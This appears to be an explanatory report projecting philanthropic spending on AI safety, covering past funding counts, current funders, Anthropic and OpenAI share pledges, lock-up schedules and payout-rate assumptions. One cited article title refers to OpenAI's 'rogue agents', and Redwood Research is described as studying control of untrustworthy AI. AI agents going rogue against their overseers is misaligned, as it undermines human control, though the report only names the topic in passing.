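# Projected growth of philanthropic spending on AI safety and what it means for donors

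## What counts as AI safety philanthropy and how much has been spent

AI safety philanthropy is charitable money for research, policy work and training that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and for courses that bring new people into the field. The term excludes AI companies' safety budgets and government programmes. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

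Growth this fast makes a donor's choices harder, because the good a dollar does today depends on how much others spend later. If others are about to give a great deal, a gift now reaches a field that is still short of money, while the same gift in five years may make little difference. But if others give little or stop giving, a donor who held money back may be one of the few still able to fund the work.

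*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) gives a numerical example of the danger of waiting to donate. The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all philanthropic funding. She could give $1 billion this year and supply half of the total, or invest it and give $10 billion once it has grown tenfold. But other donors hold AI shares too, and the $100 billion a year that they were going to give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her $10 billion is then only about 1% of the total, down from 50% if she had given this year. The numbers are deliberately extreme, and the model assumes that a given share of funding does the same amount of good in every year, which people who favour waiting would deny. Still, the result depends almost entirely on the guess about other donors.

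### Assets, grants and the next dollar

Headlines about charitable fortunes usually give assets, meaning wealth that people have pledged to charity or that foundations already hold. Grants are the money given out in a year, and the payout rate is the share of assets that goes out as grants. A foundation with $2 billion that grants $100 million in a year has a payout rate of 5%. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that $370 billion of new philanthropic assets is coming, mostly from shares in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same interview, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calculates that a payout rate of 10% would mean roughly $40 billion of grants a year. A rate of 5% would mean half as much.

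Those grants would go to all kinds of causes. A donor's cause share is the fraction of their giving that goes to AI safety, and it varies a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, put 86% of its $34 million into AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes that year (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and roughly a third of it went to AI safety.

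Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, describes the path from wealth to grants as a funnel. Donors can sell only some of their wealth, pay out only some of what they can sell, and give only some of the payout to AI safety. If a donor has pledged $10 billion, can sell half of it, pays out 10% of that half each year and gives 30% of the payout to AI safety, the field receives $150 million a year, or 1.5% of the pledge.

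Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that provides an immediate tax deduction and makes grants later, with no required yearly payout. Someone who puts $10 million into one this December can deduct it this year and leave it there for a decade, during which none of it reaches an AI safety group. Much of the money in these funds does reach charities. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, lists a $600,000 gift from Tallinn in January 2025 that came from a donor-advised fund.

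Donors should care about marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, which can be very different from what the average dollar has done. A laboratory may have made a great discovery with its first million dollars but have only minor uses for another hundred thousand, such as nicer offices. Marginal value usually falls as more money arrives in the same period, because funders pick the best projects first. Economists call this diminishing returns. If a fund has money for twelve grants but only ten good applications, spending it all means funding two weaker ones.

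Carol N's share rule assumes steeply diminishing returns: if the year's total doubles, each dollar does half as much good. Taken literally, the rule implies that a dollar given in 2019, when the field received about $40 million, did forty times as much good as a dollar given in a year with $1.6 billion. That is probably too steep, because the field in 2019 had few organisations and few people to hire, so its absorptive capacity, the amount it could use well in a year, was also small. But even a smaller factor would support a case for front-loading, which means giving more now because later money will do less good.

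### The spending record

Nobody keeps an official series on AI safety philanthropy. The available totals come from separate counts that used different rules, so knowing a count's rules is about as important as knowing its total.

The oldest careful count is by Seb Farquhar, writing in 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It covers organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence, and it counts money when the work was done rather than when the grant was made. In 2014 the field was almost entirely two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in the field. The 2017 figure is a rough forecast. The article's table gives $9.09 million and its chart gives $10.5 million, partly because the chart includes a guess for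 a group that trains people in rationality.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that donors gave $40 million to AI safety in 2019. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019 and added a guess for other donors. The estimate covers only donors who give as part of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. AI safety received 10% of their giving, compared with 44% for global health.

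McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses grant databases and reports that in 2023 about $46 million came from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Coefficient Giving has since published its own series, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting new people and organisations). The widest current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose rows for thirteen funders add up to the table's totals.

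| Year | Amount | Growth factor per year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | – | Spending at the time of the work, company teams included | CEA |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 1.9 | Same | CEA |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 2.0 | Same | CEA |
| 2017 | $9.09m | 1.4 | Same, forecast | CEA |
| 2019 | about $40m | 2.1, across definitions | Grants by effective altruism funders | 80,000 Hours |
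| 2023 | about $80m | 1.2, across definitions | Grants by three funders | McAleese |
| 2024 | $168m | – | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351m | 2.1 | Same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1bn | over 2.8 | Same, expected | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about $566m | – | Thirteen funders, with some double counting | Manifund |
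| 2026 | about $1.85bn | 3.3 | Same, expected | Manifund |

Growth factors are somewhat reliable within a single series but much less so across different series. For example, CEA's 2017 forecast includes $2.1 million of company spending, while 80,000 Hours' 2019 figure includes none. Excluding company spending from the 2017 forecast raises the yearly growth factor between the two from 2.1 to 2.4.

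Growth was also uneven. It was slow from 2019 to 2023, the period in which the FTX Future Fund started and collapsed. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It shut down that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that grants for reducing existential risk and other long-term causes were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022.

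A somewhat stricter tally from July 2026 estimates that philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits is about $1.6 billion for the year, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else, and that giving has recently grown about 1.6 times a year. That rate looks like a long-run average. Starting from $40 million in 2019, it would bring giving to $1.07 billion in 2026, not far from the field's current level. It does not match the last two years, when Coefficient Giving's commitments first doubled and then nearly tripled.

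Projections depend heavily on which of these rates is used. From $1.6 billion in 2026, spending would reach $4.1 billion in 2028 if it multiplied by 1.6 each year, and $13 billion if it multiplied by 2.85. The faster rate is largely due to one funder's decision to speed up, and no single funder can keep tripling its giving, so sustaining that rate would require new donors.

### Why counts of the same year disagree

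Estimates of AI safety spending differ widely even for a single funder in a year that is long over. For Coefficient Giving in 2024, a count of the technical safety grants in its public database came to $28 million. A broader tally from January 2025 found $63.6 million in AI safety grants, and Coefficient Giving itself reports $168 million. The highest figure is six times the lowest, but all three may well be correct, since they may count different grants.

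Some of the gap comes from differences in scope. Technical research is only part of the field, and it is unclear what else should count. McAleese estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on whose work qualifies. He also estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million on safety staff, which would raise the 2023 total by 40%. But adding company spending to grants can mislead. CEA pointed out that a researcher who moves from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI raises measured spending about tenfold, and may well do the same work as before.

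Timing is a larger problem now that grants run for several years. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, more than three times what CEA forecast the whole field would spend that year. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figures also include multi-year grants, with more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and, it seems, $68 million for Epoch AI over three. These two grants total about $138 million in commitments but support yearly budgets of about $58 million. The jump in commitments in 2026 therefore overstates the jump in work done that year, and grantees will keep spending the money in 2027 and 2028 even if new commitments fall.

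The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an even wider gap between commitments and payments. Manifund's bulletin cites a September 2026 report that the foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

Some grants are also missing from every public list. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to the new alignment research organisation Resolution, was not in its database at the start of November. The two public lists that Manifund uses showed $287 million for 2026 up to that point, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. Published totals can also shrink. One of the two lists lost $12 million of its 2025 grants within two weeks, apparently because someone re-dated or reclassified them. The lists now total $409 million for 2025, while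 Coefficient Giving's own figure, which covers a narrower set of work, is $351 million.

Manifund has tried to fix the problem with a database of grants. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across all years as of August 2026, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the increase is new giving, and some is presumably older giving that the database had missed. An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund uses its own guesses for funders that do not report.

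Even Coefficient Giving's total for all causes is uncertain. According to Smith's interview, it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reports that about half of this is a one-off $1 billion for global health. The global health money, over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more than $2 billion, before counting any money for farm animals. The $2 billion may be a cautious round number, or it may count payments while the AI safety figure counts commitments.

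### Who gives now

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, has the best current list. Many of its figures are estimates, and the last column gives any reason for caution.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the money comes from, and caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI; no list of AI grants yet |
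| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises; the target comes from a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit; an upper limit that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors in several countries; it had raised over $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
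| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others; first round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors; it publishes no yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Its own donors, including Coefficient Giving; small, fast grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | The investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50m over three to seven years |
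| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors on its open platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 |

The rows overlap. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and the tentative plan for Lightcone Commons' first round included about $5 million more from him. BlueDot Impact regrants money and has a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund thinks the double counting is too small to matter much overall, which seems right for the dollar total. The overlap matters more for counting independent decision-makers, of whom there are fewer than thirteen.

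Estimates differ on how far the field depends on Coefficient Giving. Its share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026 on Manifund's figures, but is 75% in 2026 on the stricter July tally. The difference is almost entirely in how much other funders give, which is $852 million on Manifund's figures and about $400 million on the July tally. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy could account for the gap, since Manifund's total for other funders is $402 million without them. That match may be a coincidence, but the figures for those two funders are also among the least certain in the table, and a cautious donor should probably plan on the lower total until the grants appear.

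Because the field depends heavily on one funder, a smaller donor's gift can allow that funder to give more. In advice to other donors, written when it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Each dollar such a grantee receives from someone else lets it accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. The donor therefore moves about twice what she gives, provided that Good Ventures has the extra dollar to spend and would not have put it to equally good use elsewhere.

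## The wealth expected to pay for future grants

Most of the wealth expected to fund much larger grants in the future is shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A charity already owns some of these shares, while the rest belong to individuals and a company that have only promised to donate them. These holdings also differ in who will choose the grants and how soon the shares can be sold.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 in the largest listing in history. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own. The founders, many of the employees and the company had already promised to give shares away, and those shares now have a market price.

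### The founders' pledge

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press (AP), in a report carried by KSL, values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. The share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* give a similar figure. After the listing, the seven hold about 1.67 billion shares, split almost equally, which are worth $139 billion at $83 each. Eighty percent of that is $111 billion, or almost $113 billion if the shares they sold are included.

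In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, so a founder who changes their mind can keep the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the AP that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

The need to keep voting control, a common reason for founders to hold on to shares, is fairly weak at Anthropic. A single special share, held by an entity called Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the company's votes, so the seven founders could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and still have a majority.

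Some giving may have started already. Donor-advised funds hold 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth $384 million at the listing price. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes these shares by proxy and is the most likely donor. The founders also have cash they can give now. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing for $280 million before tax, so the seven together received nearly $2 billion, more than the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026. How much of it will go to AI safety is unknown. The only gift in the news so far is for another cause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

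### Employee pledges and the company match

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half of them take part in its donation programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Participants pledge shares to charitable causes of their choice. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. A $1 million donation of shares therefore provides $4 million to charity if it comes from an early employee and $2 million if it comes from a recent hire.

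TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add about $53 billion, at around $95 a share. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats the estimate and explains that the $53 billion is based on the more than 550 million shares Anthropic reserved in its filing to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. The $23 billion figure is less certain. If both figures are right, the average match is about 2.3 to 1, which would mean that staff on the 3-to-1 terms made about 65% of the pledges by value.

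At $83 a share, the pledges are worth about $20 billion and the match about $46 billion. The average pledge among some 2,650 participants would be $7.6 million, though a few hundred early employees probably account for a large part of the total.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of these donors' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. The share going to AI safety may well be higher than for any other pool of wealth in this section. But interviews are weak evidence of what thousands of people will each do with money that most of them do not have yet.

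The company gives its matching shares only when the employee donates theirs, so if an early employee drops a $1 million pledge, charities lose $4 million. The match also gives employees a good reason to keep their pledges.

A completed gift may still take a while to reach a working charity. Anthropic partners with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects these younger donors to give quickly. Anthropic makes its match in a separate class of stock, Class N. The Class N shares it sold privately alongside the listing do not automatically become freely tradable. If the matching shares have the same restriction, the charities and funds that receive them may have to wait before selling.

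### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. That is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at $83 a share, so the fund is slightly larger than the employee pledges and the match combined.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch takes the listing price as the baseline, which puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. Another 2% would be about 340 million shares, worth $42 billion at that price. The board would not have to add them if the threshold were reached.

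The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity, and Anthropic has yet to publish the fund's governance rules. For now, its only known overseers are Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how they get their seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose arrangements limit its five trustees' financial interest in the company, elects three directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

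Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. If he is right about the founders, the same seven people have the largest say over both their own pledges and the fund, about $182 billion at the listing price. Donors who count the pledges and the fund as independent sources may be overestimating how varied the field's funding will become.

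Anthropic has said the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly. It has ruled out lobbying and political giving, which excludes part of AI policy work, but the fund could still support research and training. Some of the possible uses, such as payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI, would not count as AI safety philanthropy.

The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers, about 0.3% of its value at $83. Anthropic announced this before the fund itself, so the commitment is a poor guide to how fast the fund will spend. The company also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, from outside the fund.

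### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which held a 26% stake after the company restructured in October 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of that year.

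The company has become much more valuable since then. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that its valuation rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November. The value of a 26% stake would have risen from about $220 billion to $325 billion.

The $325 billion is probably too high, because OpenAI issued new shares in the March round. Investors paid $122 billion for about 14% of the company, at a valuation of $852 billion, which reduced every existing holder's percentage. If the foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion at the latest valuation. Its rights to further shares may make up some of the difference.

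The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the most firmly committed of the large pools, because a nonprofit already owns the shares and the money doesn't depend on a pledge that someone could revoke. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring, but the law doesn't require the foundation to spend at any particular rate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the foundation, despite its name, is legally a public charity. It is therefore exempt from the rule that most large US foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year. On assets of $167 billion, that rule would require about $8.4 billion a year.

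Actual grants were $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of year-end assets. The board that makes the decisions shares all but one of its members with the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that such an arrangement "does not speak to independent decision-making".

The foundation's grantmaking has sped up a lot in 2026. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, the foundation approved $1 billion of grant commitments in the eight months to early December and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion is far more than the earlier $41 million, but still less than 0.4% of a $275 billion stake.

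The foundation has also pledged an initial $25 billion to two areas, health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The second could include a good deal of AI safety work. In January OpenAI declined to give a timeline for the money, so it is hard to estimate from the pledge how much the foundation will spend in any particular year.

The shares are also hard to turn into cash while OpenAI remains private. The company delayed its listing this year, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that the listing is now likely in 2027. Until then, the foundation would have to find private buyers for any shares it wanted to sell.

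### Good Ventures and its former Anthropic stake

Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, has no such delay. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014, according to KSL, and its spending is a rough guide to the wealth behind it. The $2 billion it plans to give in 2026 would be a 10% payout from $20 billion or 5% from $40 billion, though the actual rate may be different. Moskovitz and Tuna can add money whenever they like, and Berger says Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster because it expects more donors to arrive.

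Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. This money is more firmly committed to charity than the money Anthropic's founders have pledged, because the couple have already given up the shares.

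The nonprofit's stake in Anthropic could be very large by the standards of AI safety. At the listing price, each 0.1% of the company is worth $1.5 billion, about as much as the whole field receives in a year. The size of the stake also affects when the nonprofit can sell. Outside investors with less than 0.5% of the company, or about $7.5 billion of shares, can start selling in December 2026, while some larger holders face restrictions for up to a year.

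### When the shares can move

Those restrictions are part of the lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell most of their shares. Companies use lock-ups to prevent a rush of sales from lowering the share price. Anthropic's lock-up also delays gifts, and the AP reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists every stage in the prospectus, and the table below shows the main ones. The latest dates are counted from 18 November 2026, when Anthropic priced the shares. The share numbers are the most that holders may sell, and actual sales could be far lower.

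| When | What opens up |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 316 million shares from employees and from directors and officers who are not founders |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Four further releases of roughly 300 to 350 million shares each |
| After the 2026 annual results, probably in January | Up to 1.7 billion shares, then five smaller releases |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by 17 May 2027 | Up to 3 billion shares; founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings |
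| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by 18 November 2027 | Up to 1.9 billion shares, including the rest of the founders' holdings |

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The remaining 55% must wait until later. Spring 2027 matters so much to charities because the largest scheduled release of shares follows the first-quarter results.

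Selling the remaining 55% will be slow even after the lock-up ends. Most employees must then sell through a trading plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must wait another 60 days before the first sale. Mint describes the rules for sales, and gifts of shares may work differently.

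The founders will have to wait even longer. The 29% they may transfer in spring is about 485 million shares, worth $40 billion at $83 a share. Even if they gave all of it to charity, they would have met only 36% of their pledge. They could not give the rest until November 2027 or shortly before.

### Adding up the pools

TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion for Anthropic-related giving covers the fund, the employee pledges and the match, but not the founders. Adding the AP's $112 billion for the founders gives $268 billion. But that sum mixes two share prices, since TechCrunch used about $95 and the AP used $83. Adding up the shares first and applying one price to the total avoids this problem.

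| Pool | Shares | At $41.50 | At $83 | At $95 | At $124.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.34bn | $56bn | $111bn | $127bn | $167bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85bn | $35bn | $71bn | $81bn | $106bn |
| Company match | 0.56bn | $23bn | $46bn | $53bn | $69bn |
| Employee pledges | 0.24bn | $10bn | $20bn | $23bn | $30bn |
| Total | 2.99bn | $124bn | $248bn | $284bn | $372bn |

At $124.50 the board could also make its first addition to the fund, which would raise the last total to about $414 billion.

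Anthropic has said that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, which provides a rough check on the table. If 850 million shares are 5% of the company, the 2.99 billion in the table are 17.6%. The difference could be due to rounding, or to shares that donors have already given away and pledges made after September.

The employee pledges might include some of the founders' pledges, but the overlap is probably small, because matching the founders' whole pledge at 3 to 1 would take about 4 billion shares and Anthropic has reserved little more than 550 million.

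Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the total by about $3 billion. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares closed 17.1% above the listing price on their first day, which added $42 billion to these pools on paper. In early trading the next day, they fell by as much as 10%, which removed up to $29 billion. Investors had earlier expected the listing to value Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). At that valuation, the table's total would have been about $331 billion.

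Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake raises the total at $83 from $248 billion to about $523 billion, or $573 billion if the foundation still owns 26%. Both are well above the $370 billion that Ransohoff estimated in May. The foundation's $25 billion pledge and the Public Benefit Fund's $200 million don't add to the total, because the money would come from assets already counted.

The sum leaves out Good Ventures and its former Anthropic stake, which have no reliable public value, and some smaller holdings. For example, it omits a donor-advised fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic shares in the listing. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, set up the fund.

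Only the OpenAI Foundation's $275 billion, a little over half of the $523 billion, already belongs to a charity. Another $131 billion depends on founders and employees keeping their promises. The remaining $117 billion consists of the fund, which Anthropic controls, and the match, which Anthropic owes only as employees donate.

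## From wealth to yearly spending on AI safety

The Anthropic and OpenAI shares that may go to charity are worth more than $500 billion, while AI safety groups will receive less than $2 billion in 2026. A projection of how much of this wealth will reach the field each year is a product of six factors:

Yearly spending on AI safety = company value × share of the company that the donors own × share of their holding that they pledge × share of the pledge that they can sell × payout rate × cause share

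Company value, ownership and the pledge determine the size of the pool, and the other three factors determine how much of it is granted to one cause in a single year. If a pool pays out 10% a year and does not grow, it shrinks by half in under seven years, so yearly spending can stay at the same level only if share prices rise or new pledges come in.

### An example with Anthropic's founders

For the seven founders, 2028 is the first full year after their lock-up ends. At the listing price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The founders own about 9.3%, or $139 billion, and 80% of that is $111 billion.

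The remaining factors are guesses. This estimate assumes the founders can sell half of the pledged shares, or $55.5 billion. They could legally sell all $111 billion by then, but selling that much of one company's stock quickly would probably push down the price. At a payout rate of 10%, the $55.5 billion provides $5.55 billion a year for all causes. With a cause share of 30%, AI safety gets $1.67 billion of that, about as much as the whole field receives in 2026.

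The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Factor | Start | Low | High | AI safety spending, low to high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company value | $1.5tn | $0.75tn | $2.25tn | $0.83bn to $2.5bn | 3.0 |
| Share owned | 9.3% | 8.4% | 9.3% | $1.5bn to $1.67bn | 1.1 |
| Share pledged | 80% | 40% | 80% | $0.83bn to $1.67bn | 2.0 |
| Share they can sell | 50% | 29% | 100% | $0.97bn to $3.3bn | 3.4 |
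| Payout rate | 10% | 3% | 25% | $0.50bn to $4.2bn | 8.3 |
| Cause share | 30% | 10% | 86% | $0.56bn to $4.8bn | 8.6 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors with the widest plausible ranges matter most. These are the payout rate and the cause share. The low payout rate is typical of very rich households, and the high one is typical of donor-advised funds. The low cause share is the share of their giving that effective altruism donors put toward AI safety in 2019, and the high one is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's share in 2025. Both factors depend on what donors decide later, so Anthropic's filings provide little information about them. Ownership matters least because it is mostly known from the filings.

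Company value has a narrower range in the table, but it can change within days. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third trading day. Each $1 change in the share price changes the projection by about $20 million a year. The projection therefore fell by about $480 million a year over those three trading days, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

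Spending would be $22 million a year with every factor at its low value and $36 billion with every factor at its high value. Neither is likely, but the factors may well be correlated. A donor who is very worried about AI will probably give faster and direct more of the money to AI safety. Suppose half of the money belongs to donors who pay out 15% a year and give 50% of that to AI safety, and the other half to donors who pay out 5% and give 10% of that. Multiplying the average payout rate of 10% by the average cause share of 30% gives 3% of the money a year, but the true figure is 4% because the donors who pay out fastest also give the largest share to AI safety. In the founders' example, the same adjustment would raise spending from $1.67 billion to $2.2 billion.

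### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known projection covers all causes. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools in May:

- The OpenAI Foundation had about $220 billion, which was 26% of a company worth $850 billion.
- Anthropic's founders had about $90 billion. She multiplied a $900 billion valuation by 13% ownership and the 80% pledge.
- Anthropic's employees had about $60 billion. An earlier estimate had put $20 billion to $40 billion in their donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that to $900 billion gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and she chose a figure near the bottom.

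The total is $370 billion, so paying out 10% a year would come to $37 billion a year. If valuations doubled and donors paid out 15%, the figure would be $111 billion a year, which she rounds to about $100 billion.

Her 13% figure for the founders' stake was too high, since they own about 9.3% after the listing. But Anthropic's value has risen enough since May to more than offset this. At November's values, her three pools total about $452 billion, and a 10% payout would be $45 billion a year.

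The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year essentially repeats Ransohoff's calculation, so it should not count as a second estimate.

Ransohoff calls her figure target spending because donors may not find enough projects they want to fund. She leaves out two of the six factors by assuming that donors can sell everything and by not estimating how much will go to AI safety. If 5% of her $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion, and at 30% it would get about $11 billion.

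The projection is weakest on the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 60% of the assets Ransohoff counts. At a 10% payout, the foundation would have to give $22 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion in 2026. Even if it gave much more than it does now, its payout could still be far below 10%.

### How much donors pay out in a year

Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. In a public discussion on 9 July 2026, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, disagreed about how fast the money will move. Reich said Ransohoff's figure could be a radical overestimate, because giving rates among the wealthy have stayed at around 1% or 1.5% a year. Berger called a rate of about 10% "not a crazy assumption" and said donor-advised funds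 pay out around 20%.

Reich's rate is gifts divided by everything rich people own, while Berger's is grants divided by the money donors have already put into their charitable accounts. Jeffrey Bradach gives a figure similar to Reich's in *Slow Philanthropy*, an essay for the consultancy Bridgespan. He reports that US households with at least $500 million give 1.2% of their total assets a year, a rate that barely changed between 2017 and 2023.

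A donor can pay out a large share of her donor-advised fund each year while giving away a small share of her wealth. Suppose she has $1 billion, keeps $60 million in the fund, and grants $12 million a year from it. Her yearly grants equal 20% of the fund but only 1.2% of her wealth.

If Anthropic's founders gave away 1.2% of their $139 billion each year, they would give about $1.7 billion a year to all causes. That equals 3% of the $55.5 billion they can sell in the example, so the table's lowest payout rate is 3%. Some donors give much more. Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues (2024) found that about half of the 25 most generous givers in the US had already given away more than 20% of their wealth, though that total built up over years. It is also well below the 80% that the founders have promised.

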